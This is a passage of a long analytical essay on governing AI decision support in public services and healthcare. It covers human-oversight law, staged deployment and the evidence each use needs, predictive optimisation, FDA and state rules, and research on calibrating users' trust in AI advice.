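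The EU's AI Act also covers systems that only assist an official. It classes many systems that public authorities use to assess benefits or asylum claims as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias and disregard the output. Agencies must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must tell the people affected about the system's use. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main reasons for the decision. A system can avoid the high-risk category if it only does narrow or preparatory work and doesn't profile people, and the maker of a summarising tool might well claim this exemption.

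Most of these duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law which took effect in July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as benefits, asylum and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The right to an explanation applies only to high-risk systems, so it is likely to have little practical effect before those dates. Until then, people in the EU have to rely mainly on the GDPR, human rights law and each country's rules on official decisions.

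### Whether human oversight can do its job

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that laws of this kind expect too much of officials. He examined 41 policies. Some banned decisions without human involvement, some emphasised that officials could overrule the system, and others required human involvement to be meaningful. He argues that people generally can't provide the oversight that all these policies require, because they follow bad advice, reject good advice and can seldom tell the two apart.

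His second argument is that when lawmakers assume oversight works, an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame her for missing an error she had no means of detecting. The Home Office's answers about asylum summaries illustrate the risk. When an MP asked how it would keep inaccurate summaries away from caseworkers, Norris began by explaining that a human remained "in the loop". Training may not solve the problem, since the trained doctors in Lahore still followed an LLM's mistakes.

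Green wants agencies to carry the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing why the decision is suitable for one and show by experiment that its staff can oversee the algorithm. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and could reject it.

Human oversight works under some conditions, and lawmakers can require them. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the system and the case, control over her own conduct, and the right intentions. The staff in Allegheny County seem to have met these conditions well enough to avoid following many wrong scores. Robodebt is a warning against removing people from decisions because they are imperfect. Besides catching errors, an official can listen to a claimant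 whose situation the designers never imagined, and she can be made to give reasons in court.

The reply refutes the view that human oversight is useless, but Green's proposal doesn't depend on that view. He and his critics can agree that oversight works in some offices and fails in others. An agency can't tell whether its own oversight works by reading its policy, so it has to test its staff. The Home Office, for example, could give caseworkers invented transcripts with summaries that omit a decisive fact, give them their usual amount of time, and count how often they find the fact. If most of them miss it, telling claimants that a human made the decision would be true but would give them little protection.

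## Choosing between narrow and broad use

Suppose a clinic has tested a chatbot that advises patients with a cough how soon to see a doctor, and patients make better decisions with it than without it. The clinic could broaden the chatbot's use in different ways. It could offer the chatbot to patients with chest pain or to people outside the clinic, use it for decisions about long-term treatment, or let it book appointments by itself.

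| | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One question, such as how soon to see a doctor about a cough | Any health question |
| Users | Trained staff, or the patients of one clinic | Anyone with a phone |
| Time span | Results appear within days | Results appear after decades |
| Freedom to act on the advice | A professional checks it first | The user acts at once, or the system acts for her |

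A use can be narrow in one respect and broad in another. A bail score does one task for a few trained users, but a judge can jail someone within minutes of reading it. Whoever deploys such a tool therefore has to justify each extension of its use separately.

### What narrow use makes easier and what it gives up

Narrow uses with quick results are easier to justify mainly because they are easier to test. A single task can go wrong in fewer ways, and the clinic can recruit test participants who resemble its patients. If 100 people a day use the cough chatbot and the clinic learns within a week who needed urgent care, it will have 3,000 results in just over a month. Getting as many results for advice about blood-pressure tablets would take decades, and every patient in the meantime would be exposed to any mistake.

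Restricting AI advice to professional users excludes people who can't reach a professional. Many of them already use general chatbots. TechTarget's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT Health to all adult U.S. users* cites figures from KFF, a health research organisation, showing that 29% of American adults use AI to answer medical questions, up from 17% two years earlier.

Narrow tools also perform poorly on problems that cross specialties. A tool for joint pain might recommend ibuprofen to a patient with arthritis, while a tool for blood pressure recommends a stronger tablet to the same patient. Each recommendation could be reasonable alone, but ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, and taking it with some blood-pressure drugs can damage the kidneys. A broader system that considered both conditions could detect the conflict.

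The largest loss from narrow use may be advice on long-term questions. A patient deciding whether to take a tablet for thirty years has more at stake than one deciding whether to see a doctor on Tuesday or Thursday. An organisation that insisted on seeing results first could not offer that advice for decades, though process supervision can provide some evidence about it sooner.

### How much evidence each use needs

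A simple rule shows how quickly the burden of evidence grows. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show with 95% confidence that serious errors occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, the clinic needs to check about 3,000 cases and find none. If it finds a single serious error, it needs about 4,700 cases in total.

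Even a system with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only about a 22% chance of passing this test with 3,000 clean cases. The rule also depends on reviewers noticing every serious error. If they notice only half, 3,000 apparently clean cases support an upper bound of 2 in 1,000.

Suppose the clinic wants to use the chatbot for 50 purposes. If success at one provides no evidence about the others, the clinic needs 3,000 clean cases for each, or 150,000 in total. That gives 95% confidence in each bound separately. To be 95% confident that all 50 bounds hold at once, the clinic would need about 6,900 clean cases for each purpose, or 345,000 in total.

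If the clinic tested 60 cases of each of its 50 uses and found no errors, the pooled 3,000 results would show that the average error rate across uses was probably below 1 in 1,000. But the upper bound for any single use would be 3 ÷ 60, or 5%. If one use went wrong 5% of the time and the others never did, the average would still be 1 in 1,000, and everyone harmed would be in the same group of patients.

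### When evidence carries over to a new use

Evidence from one use usually carries over to others to some extent. A model that copies doses correctly from 3,000 documents about heart drugs will probably copy doses of lung drugs correctly too. If each case from the first use counted as half a case for each of the other 49, the clinic would need 1,500 more cases for each of those, or 76,500 cases in all, including the first 3,000.

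Nobody knows in advance how much the evidence from one use should count toward another, but a clinic can check whether it is counting too much. Before testing a new use, it can predict the error rate from the uses it has already tested, then compare that prediction with the results from a few hundred new cases. If its predictions are repeatedly right, it has some reason to test the next similar use less heavily. Evidence is most likely to carry over when the new use has the same kinds of input, users and mistakes as the old one.

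Evidence can fail to carry over even when the task stays the same. The project page for *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a sepsis warning tool that the software company Epic released in 2017. Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted the tool. A 2021 study measured an AUC of 0.63, and Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version.

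The same page describes a problem with the Public Safety Assessment, the bail score that Dane County tested. Its developers used 1.5 million cases from about 300 American jurisdictions, but in some places that use the score, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases. Suppose a score flags 60% of people who will reoffend violently and 10% of people who won't. If 400 of 10,000 defendants will reoffend violently, the score flags 1,200 people, including 240 (20%) who will. If only 40 will, it flags 1,020 people, including 24 (about 2%) who will. The score separates the two groups equally well in both cases, but in the second, a court that jailed everyone the score flagged would be wrong about 98% of the time.

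Evaluators of broad systems must also choose which cases to test. According to Digital Health Insights, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has acknowledged that test methods for software with limited inputs and fixed outputs may not suit generative AI. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the agency as considering a "competency-based approach" inspired by how clinicians qualify. Examiners test doctors on only a sample of diseases, because doctors who do well on the sample usually do reasonably well on the rest.

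An LLM's abilities may be more uneven than a doctor's. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, a model's exam score on a condition did little to predict whether patients using the model would respond correctly. A competency test could still work, but its designers would have to show that passing it predicts performance on uses the test doesn't cover.

### A choice between two tools

A health service might be able to pay for only one of two tools. The narrow tool would serve 10,000 people, with an average net benefit of 0.02 units per person. A unit could be one serious illness prevented, after subtracting any that the tool causes. The broad tool would serve a million people, with an expected benefit of 0.01 units per person. The total benefit would be 200 units for the narrow tool (10,000 × 0.02) and an expected 10,000 units for the broad one (1,000,000 × 0.01).

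The health service knows much less about the broad tool, whose true benefit could lie anywhere between −0.02 and 0.04 units per person, so the service could gain up to 40,000 units or lose up to 20,000. On the expected figures alone, the broad tool is still the better choice as long as its average benefit is above 0.0002 units per person. But the true benefit would fall below that threshold if the estimate of 0.01 were about 0.01 too high, which is a small error compared with the width of the range.

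The choice is easier if the health service can start small. In the table, the true benefit is equally likely to be −0.02, 0.01 or 0.04. The staged release begins with 10,000 people chosen to represent the million, and stops there if the tool does harm.

| True benefit per person | Release to everyone | Staged release |
|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | −20,000 | −200 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.04 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
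| Average | 10,000 | 16,600 |

Staging cuts the largest possible loss to a hundredth and raises the average benefit by two-thirds, because the health service can stop after learning that the tool is harmful. The table leaves out the benefit lost by waiting, but staging remains better on average unless the delay reduces the other 990,000 people's benefit by more than 40%.

However, the first stage has to be informative. If one person in ten would normally have the serious illness, comparing 10,000 users with 10,000 similar people without the tool would measure the benefit to within about 0.008 units, which is precise enough to distinguish −0.02 from 0.01. But if the harm takes ten years to appear, a one-year pilot could produce a good result for a tool that should never have been extended. The pilot also has to cover the broad use, since testing the tool on 10,000 people with coughs would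 provide little evidence about chest pain.

It helps to extend use along one of the four lines at a time. A health service that adds new tasks and new users together may be unable to tell which caused a rise in errors. It could first run the tool without showing anyone its advice, then let doctors use it, and only then offer it to patients. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* reports that the FDA is also considering the first of these stages. The service should set an error limit for each stage beforehand and stop the expansion if errors reach it.

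### The cost of withholding useful advice

Caution can also harm people. If the health service chose the narrow tool and never tried the broad one, it would give up an expected 9,800 units. The people who would have benefited might never know, whereas anyone harmed by the broad tool could complain. An official who fears blame therefore has a reason to wait longer than is good for patients.

Businesses that sell AI often make this argument. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly judged rules, whether too strict or too lax, could delay patients' access to beneficial tools. The Chamber's members include device manufacturers and AI developers, so they stand to gain from lighter rules, but delays would harm patients whether or not they did.

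The effect of restricting or extending a chatbot's use depends on what people would do without it. Suppose people make the right decision 70% of the time with a chatbot, 85% with a doctor and 50% with neither. In a population of 1,000, of whom 200 have no doctor, switching everyone to the chatbot would add 40 right decisions among those 200 and lose 120 among the other 800. Offering it only to people without a doctor would add 40 and lose none. Restricting it to patients who already have a doctor would exclude the people it could help.

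The argument holds only if the advice is useful, and the 50% has to include whatever people can find with a search engine. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, chatbot users chose no better than people who used their ordinary sources. A government might also treat a second-rate chatbot as a reason not to provide doctors. Neither point justifies refusing to test the tool where doctors are scarce, and a staged release there would settle more than further argument about averages.

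### When goals and options are unsettled

The calculations so far assume that someone can list the possible results and say how good each would be. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers who study trust in AI make the same assumption, often where it doesn't hold. They distinguish small-world problems, in which the options and possible results are known, from large-world problems, in which the goals, options or possible results are partly unknown or unknowable.

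In one example, a hiker reaches a fork in fog as a storm approaches. An AI tool correctly recommends the shorter path. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and injures her head. Her trust in the tool matched its reliability, but its advice covered only which path was shorter. She might have done better to wait, turn back or ask an experienced hiker.

Benk and Sokol conclude that calibrated trust is a useful goal only for small-world problems. To measure it, researchers need to know which answers are correct, and the options must be settled in advance. The standard must also stay the same during the conversation, but an AI can change what its user wants. For large-world problems, they want AI to help people work out their goals and choose a way of deciding, as well as choose between given options.

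The blood-pressure decision supports part of this claim. Researchers can use the evidence to check whether the patient is right to trust a chatbot's figure for how many strokes the tablets prevent. But they can't check her choice about taking the tablets in the same way, because it also depends on how much she minds dizziness, which she may not know until she has tried them.

The hiker example is less convincing as evidence against calibrated trust. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, the tool could fulfil a contract to find the shortest path, but it had no contract to find the safest. A hiker whose trust was specific enough would have relied on it only for distance. This would not have helped her work out which question to ask, which is Benk and Sokol's main point, but she would have known that the tool had not assessed safety.

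Their alternative may also require more trust. If an AI helps the patient draw up her list of options and leaves out changing her diet, she may never notice, just as an asylum caseworker may not notice what a summary omits. An error in the list can do more damage than a wrong recommendation between options she already knows. Benk and Sokol acknowledge that it is hard to judge a decision by its process, because few people would call the injured hiker's choice a success. Their argument is conceptual, and they present no experiment showing that people decide better with such a system.

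*CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed for adjusting users' trust while they use an AI system. In every session, the software classified the user as trusting the system too little before the two had exchanged a message. This happened because it calculated the system's trustworthiness from many performance and risk metrics, but the user's trust from a narrower set of signals. Subtracting one number from the other can therefore produce a false diagnosis even when the user's goals are clear.

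It makes sense to test a broad health chatbot separately on the settled and unsettled parts of a decision. Researchers can measure reliance on its factual claims in the usual way. For the unsettled parts, they can check whether patients know the main options afterwards and whether their choices fit what they said mattered to them. Researchers already test patient decision aids, such as leaflets that compare treatments, in much the same way.

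### Deciding about people by predicting their futures

A narrow task can still be hard to justify. Wang and colleagues criticise what they call predictive optimisation, which is using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. For example, a college does this if it admits the applicants who a model predicts will get the highest marks, but not if it follows a handwritten rule about test scores or trains a model to imitate its admissions officers.

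Using predictions to make decisions about people can have seven flaws. A prediction may not show which action would help. A proxy outcome may mislead, as when a company predicted patients' healthcare costs to find those with the greatest medical needs. The training data may not match the place of use, the future may be too hard to predict, and a model may perform differently across groups. A proper appeals system uses up the time that automation saved. People may also change their behaviour to get a better score. A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed when they were young, which would have given patients less reason to protect their kidneys.

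Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 possible examples of the practice. They examined eight with serious consequences, including COMPAS and the child-protection score in Allegheny County, and found at least partial evidence of all seven flaws in each. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, so developers should have to justify them before use. Currently, critics have to prove harm afterwards. In the abstract of their final version, published in 2024, they claim more cautiously that the practice fails on its own terms.

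Their best argument is that predicting an outcome is not enough to decide what to do when the decision can affect that outcome. Supporters of predictive tools compare some decisions to carrying an umbrella, where you need to know only whether it will rain because the umbrella doesn't affect the weather. Wang and colleagues found no real decision this simple in their review. The hypothetical radiotherapy model described earlier shows how serious the problem can be.

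The evidence for rejecting the whole category is weaker. Wang and colleagues chose the eight systems for their consequences, so the eight may not represent the other 39. Some of the partial evidence comes from their own analysis or from similar systems. Finding a flaw in a system also doesn't show that the alternative is better. Most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm, and in Grimon and Mills's field experiment, risk scores seem to have helped staff protect children.

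These results are compatible with a presumption against predictive tools, because Wang and colleagues let developers rebut it, and a field experiment that measures harm is an appropriate way to do so. They also accept that their criticism is weaker when a person weighs the prediction alongside other information. They ask for more justification when the decision imposes a burden, has severe consequences or leaves the person without an alternative. Bail decisions do all three, so by this standard a tool used for bail needs more justification than one that targets holiday advertisements.

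An agency that rejects individual predictions still needs a way to choose among people. Wang and colleagues suggest simple categories or a lottery among those who meet a minimum standard. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, American authorities used categories such as age and occupation instead of ranking each person by predicted risk of death. People could understand the order, argue about it and estimate when their turn would come. But some younger people at high risk probably waited longer than they would have under an accurate individual score.

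### How regulators and companies limit breadth

Medical-device law limits breadth of use through a product's intended use, the purpose for which its manufacturer offers it. In the United States, the FDA's view of that purpose helps determine whether software needs its approval. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (current version 29 January 2026), the FDA's non-binding guidance, explains which software for health professionals is not legally a device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or continuous signals such as heart traces. It must also support the professional's judgement without directing it, and let the professional review the basis for each recommendation. Software that makes recommendations to patients counts as a device, though the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some lower-risk products.

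Under the guidance, whether the FDA enforces its device rules can, surprisingly, depend on how far ahead the software predicts. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce them for software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from her weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, provided the software meets the other conditions. If the same software predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours, the FDA will regulate it. The agency reasons that a doctor in a hurry can't check the advice and is more prone to automation bias.

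That is a good reason to regulate the urgent forecast. But a hospital would know by the next day whether that forecast was right, whereas errors in the long-term one could go unnoticed for years. Having time to review the score helps a doctor only if she has something to check it against. Two lawyers, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, their commentary on the 6 January version, that the FDA's 2022 guidance had treated such risk scores as devices. They generally welcome lighter rules for low-risk software but question whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of safety, since a risk score that nobody has properly validated could harm patients.

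Generative AI makes intended use harder to define, because a user can ask a chatbot anything. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper proposing to rate generative AI devices on how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, 2026). The FDA questions whether telling patients to "talk to your doctor" makes advice less directive. It is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release if devices are monitored more afterwards. This approach would resemble a staged expansion only if the manufacturer also limited the number of early users. The discussion paper changes no rules. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds of comments.

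Some American states have set limits on AI in a single field, mental health. An Illinois law of August 2025 prohibits companies from offering AI therapy to the public. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative and supporting work, but they must review and approve any treatment recommendation, and the AI may not conduct therapy with a client. A Nevada law passed the same year bars companies from claiming that an AI system can provide professional mental healthcare. Utah allows mental-health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are not human.

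The Illinois law protects people from untested products, but it could also keep useful ones from them. In a 2025 trial by Heinz and colleagues, adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety improved more with the therapy chatbot Therabot than on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations, so the trial doesn't show that the chatbot would be safe without supervision. The ban also can't easily stop a lonely person from confiding in a general chatbot that isn't advertised as a therapist.

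AI companies set their own limits in usage policies, the rules that customers accept. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibited tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 required businesses that gave consumers advice in fields such as health and law to have a qualified professional review the advice and to disclose that they used AI. A company can change its policy at any time and has difficulty checking whether a professional was involved.

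OpenAI's health product shows how hard it is to keep health conversations separate from other uses. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced it in January as a separate space within ChatGPT where people could connect their medical records. According to TechTarget, about 70% of health conversations took place outside that space, since health also came up when people were planning meals or trips. In July, OpenAI extended the product to all American adults and let them allow ChatGPT to use their health information in any conversation.

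| Limit | Task | Users | Time span | Who stands between advice and action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on software outside its device rules | Medical recommendations without analysis of images or signals | Health professionals | No urgent decisions | A professional who can review the basis |
| Illinois law | Therapy | Licensed therapists | No limit | A therapist who approves recommendations |
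| OpenAI's usage policy, October 2025 | Tailored advice that requires a licence | Anyone | No limit | A licensed professional |
| ChatGPT Health, July 2026 | Any health question | American adults | No limit | Only the user |

OpenAI expanded the product in stages, from a group of early users to all adults. As evidence for expansion, TechTarget describes how doctors working with OpenAI found the answers more accurate, clearer and more complete. The doctors were judging the answers, though, and patients can fail to benefit from good answers. OpenAI told Digital Health, in *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026), that the stress test did not reflect typical use. If so, OpenAI could best respond by comparing the decisions real users make with and without the product.

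Rare errors matter when many people use a system. OpenAI estimates that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week (Digital Trends, *ChatGPT can now connect to your Apple Health data*). If each asked one question and one answer in 100,000 contained a serious error, more than 3,000 people a week would receive such an answer. Showing that the error rate was no higher than that would take about 300,000 cases without a serious error, even if all health questions were treated as a single use.

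OpenAI has since given AI more freedom to act in a separate product for professionals. In November 2026, *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* introduced agents that can operate healthcare software. A hospital that has tested the product's answers would need to test again before letting an agent enter an order, because a doctor who would have rejected a wrong recommendation may not notice that the agent has already carried it out.

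## Designing advice so that trust matches reliability

After deciding how widely to offer AI advice, an organisation can still change how it presents it. A hospital could show a confidence figure beside each diagnosis, add an explanation, or ask the doctor for her own answer first. It is fairly easy to make people rely on a system more or less overall, but harder to calibrate their trust so that they follow right advice more readily than wrong advice.

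### Confidence statements

The most direct method is to tell users how likely the advice is to be right. As with the medical forecasts discussed earlier, these probabilities should be calibrated, so that 80% of the answers a system gives with 80% confidence are right.

To measure how far a system falls short, researchers group its answers by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

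expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

Suppose a system gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 right (75%), and gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 24 right (60%). The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the number of answers, is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0, or 9 percentage points.

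A calibrated confidence figure can still mislead. In the 1,000 invented cases used earlier to define reliance, the AI is right 85% of the time, so showing "85%" beside every answer would be perfectly calibrated. But the same figure on every answer wouldn't help the user tell good answers from bad ones. It would also overstate the AI's reliability when she disagrees with it, which is when she needs the figure. The AI is right in only 200 of the 300 cases where she disagrees (67%), compared with 650 of the 700 where she agrees (93%).

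*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a trivia tournament. Teams drawn from 23 experienced players answered each question, saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. When the players and the AI disagreed, the AI's confidence was barely better than chance at indicating who was right. An organisation should therefore check calibration separately for cases where its users disagree with the system.

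Most chatbots don't show a confidence figure, so users have to judge an answer's reliability from its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information this loses. They took a model's internal confidence from the probability it assigned to its answer, then showed people the answer with an explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The study used 301 people in the United States and three LLMs, which answered multiple-choice or trivia questions.

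The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. People who read the models' ordinary explanations did worse, with an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60. They also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. A second set of participants saw explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". When the researchers analysed only the responses in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better.

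The participants' decisions did not become more accurate, though. Most knew too little about the multiple-choice questions to find a better answer when they doubted the model's. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Confidence figures are therefore more useful to someone who can act on doubt, for example by asking a colleague or ordering another test.

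Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues found a much larger benefit in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026). They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and a simulated AI that was right about half of them. Participants answered each puzzle, saw the AI's answer labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own answer. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label was high for right answers and low for wrong ones, but by only 2 points, which could have been chance, when the labels were reversed.

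The study calls the matching labels "well-calibrated", but its standard is stricter than the statistical one. A system that is right in 80% of its high-confidence answers is statistically calibrated, but the other 20% are confident mistakes like those that misled the participants. If labels matched in four cases out of five and people responded as they did in the experiment, the average gain would be about 16 points. Every participant also saw the puzzles in the same order, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

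People may also misread the confidence an AI expresses in words. In an experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people could rely on an AI's answer or look the answer up. They relied on confidently phrased answers nearly 90% of the time, and on plain statements such as "The answer is (A)" about as often. A chatbot that adds warnings to only some answers may therefore make the others seem certain. Participants learned to interpret calibrated phrases within about 20 rounds. But when the AI was overconfident, they relied on 81% of its confident answers in the first 20 rounds, although only 66% were right.

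People can answer medical questions more accurately when an AI admits doubt. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less and got more questions right, though they still followed some of its wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a different experiment, in which hedging reduced acceptance without improving accuracy. That can happen if people become equally wary of right and wrong answers. *Rel-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that conversational cues such as warmth also affect how much people rely on a model.

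Some designs show uncertainty visually, for example by highlighting doubtful words, but the evidence on them is mixed. In the large experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty word by word led people to agree with an LLM more often but did not make them better at detecting its errors. Marking the relations between parts of an answer led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches, perhaps because the marks made checking seem less necessary. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites one lab study in which highlighting helped users catch errors, and another in which word-level cues reduced over-reliance but often slowed users down and did not reliably improve their choices.

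Displaying a product's reliability honestly can also make it less popular. ASU News' *Showing uncertainty should build trust* (2026) describes a study, not about AI, in which blurring a chart to show uncertainty made people trust the data less. A company that judges its design by users' trust would have reason to remove the blur, even if the system deserved less trust. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), when participants received information about an AI's calibration, about 74% recognised that it was overconfident. But they also trusted its predictions less (4.4, against 5.2 without the information), so some might have rejected correct ones.

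A single percentage can hide why long-term advice is uncertain. *Shades of Uncertainty* (2026) points out that forecasts of Alzheimer's disease are uncertain partly because test results vary and partly because patients' records have gaps. More information from the patient would reduce only the uncertainty caused by gaps. A chatbot advising on blood-pressure tablets could therefore give a percentage and also say that a kidney test would change its answer.

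A confidence figure may be unreliable if it comes from asking an LLM how sure it is. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that these figures may reflect learned rhetoric and that their calibration may transfer poorly to specialised fields. It also warns that users may trust a precise number too much even when the system is well calibrated on average. A clinic has to check the figures on the kinds of cases it sees, and again after each system update.

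### Explanations

If an AI gives reasons for its advice, a user may notice that one of them is false, but she may also trust the advice more just because it comes with reasons. A team including Liao, Lombrozo and Russakovsky tested this with 308 people who answered factual questions with help from an LLM. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of such research, explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

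The difference is probably how much work it takes to check the advice. A patient can open a link and see whether a drug leaflet warns against ibuprofen. If the chatbot instead gives her three paragraphs on how the kidneys regulate blood pressure, she would need to study physiology to find any mistake, so she is likely to judge the answer by how well it reads. Explanations help most when checking them is much easier than solving the problem without them.

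The trivia tournament supports this. Explanations that pointed to specific clues in the question, which players could check for themselves, helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. But players also tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or superficially resembled the question, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right.

Long explanations can mislead in the same way. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, but no better at telling which were right. The AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when people saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

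Citing sources can also lead users to trust advice too much. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) refers to research in which citations increased trust even when they gave weak support. Apparent support from citations seemed to mislead the dermatology doctors in a similar way. A link to a forty-page guideline saves the user little work. It would be better to show the sentence that supports the advice and say who the evidence covers, so that a patient with kidney disease can see that the trial excluded people like her.

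### Stated limitations

An organisation can also tell users in advance where a system tends to fail. A nurse who knows that a skin-lesion tool is less accurate on blurred photographs can trust it less in those cases, even if she doesn't understand how the tool works.

Ventura and colleagues tested this in the skin-lesion experiment where people struggled to tell the three trust questions apart. Before seeing the assessments, participants received one of five introductions. One had no examples, one showed confident predictions, one showed unconfident predictions, and one showed both. The last also showed both, along with evidence that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's output for the same lesion.

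Only the introduction that demonstrated this weakness reliably affected how closely people's trust in individual predictions matched the AI's performance. Compared with the introduction without examples, it made a significant difference on only three of the six measures of performance. On average, the introductions accounted for about 3% of the variation in the gap between trust and performance, while the particular set of cases people saw accounted for about 31%.

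Participants didn't become better calibrated as they worked through the cases. They were never told which assessments were right, so they had little to learn from. The researchers also measured trust rather than reliance, and the two can change by different amounts. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) describes an experiment in which people's trust fell after they saw an AI make errors, but their reliance fell less.

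A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" gives the user no way to tell which advice to doubt, but *PaperTrail* cites evidence that simple disclaimers can work if they stay on the screen. A specific warning shown only when it applies, such as "this photograph is blurred", seems more promising because the user doesn't have to remember what the introduction said or recognise the problem herself.

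### Friction

Designers can make advice slightly harder to accept, so that users think before they follow it. Researchers call these techniques cognitive forcing functions. One example is asking for the user's own judgement before showing the advice. Ventura and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, which found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance. They also note that asking for a judgement first can improve the final decision, even when the AI also gives explanations.

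People who write down their own answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two, and may notice a discrepancy they would otherwise have missed. But they may also become attached to their answer, as Schemmer and colleagues suspected of their participants. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first scored slightly lower than those who saw the AI's assessment first, so answering first can't be counted on to improve accuracy.

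The other device is a forced pause. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested one with lay people who answered 30 science questions with help from a simulated AI. For each question, participants gave an initial answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Whenever a participant's last rating was above 8, the software showed the AI's advice, asked the participant to consider it carefully, and made them wait ten seconds before making a final choice.

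The pause reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. The researchers also tried a delay for participants whose trust was below 5, showing them the message "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the advice. The delay didn't make them more willing to accept correct advice. The message was also false because the AI did no extra thinking, so a hospital that used it would be deceiving its staff.

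Thirty questions are too few to show whether pauses keep working. A doctor who faces the same ten-second delay forty times a day might use it to think about the patient or to read her messages. Even when pauses work, ten seconds on each of 1,000 cases adds up to almost three hours, and in an emergency a delay can hurt the patient.

### Trust-adaptive advice

The same pause may help a person who trusts a system too much but not one who already doubts it. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tested advice that changes with the user's trust. In their experiment with doctors, those with high trust accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when trust was higher.

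The software added a short argument for the AI's answer when a user's trust was 4 or lower, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. Supporting arguments reduced "total inappropriate reliance" at low trust by 9% to 38%, depending on the task, and counter-arguments reduced it at high trust by 19% to 36%. Showing supporting arguments to everyone worked less well and made the doctors' decisions less accurate.

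The best-known figure, the 38% reduction in "total inappropriate reliance", applies only to moments of low trust when the user and the AI disagreed. The measure adds the share of right advice that users rejected to the share of wrong advice that they followed, so it gives the two rates equal weight, however common or harmful each error is.

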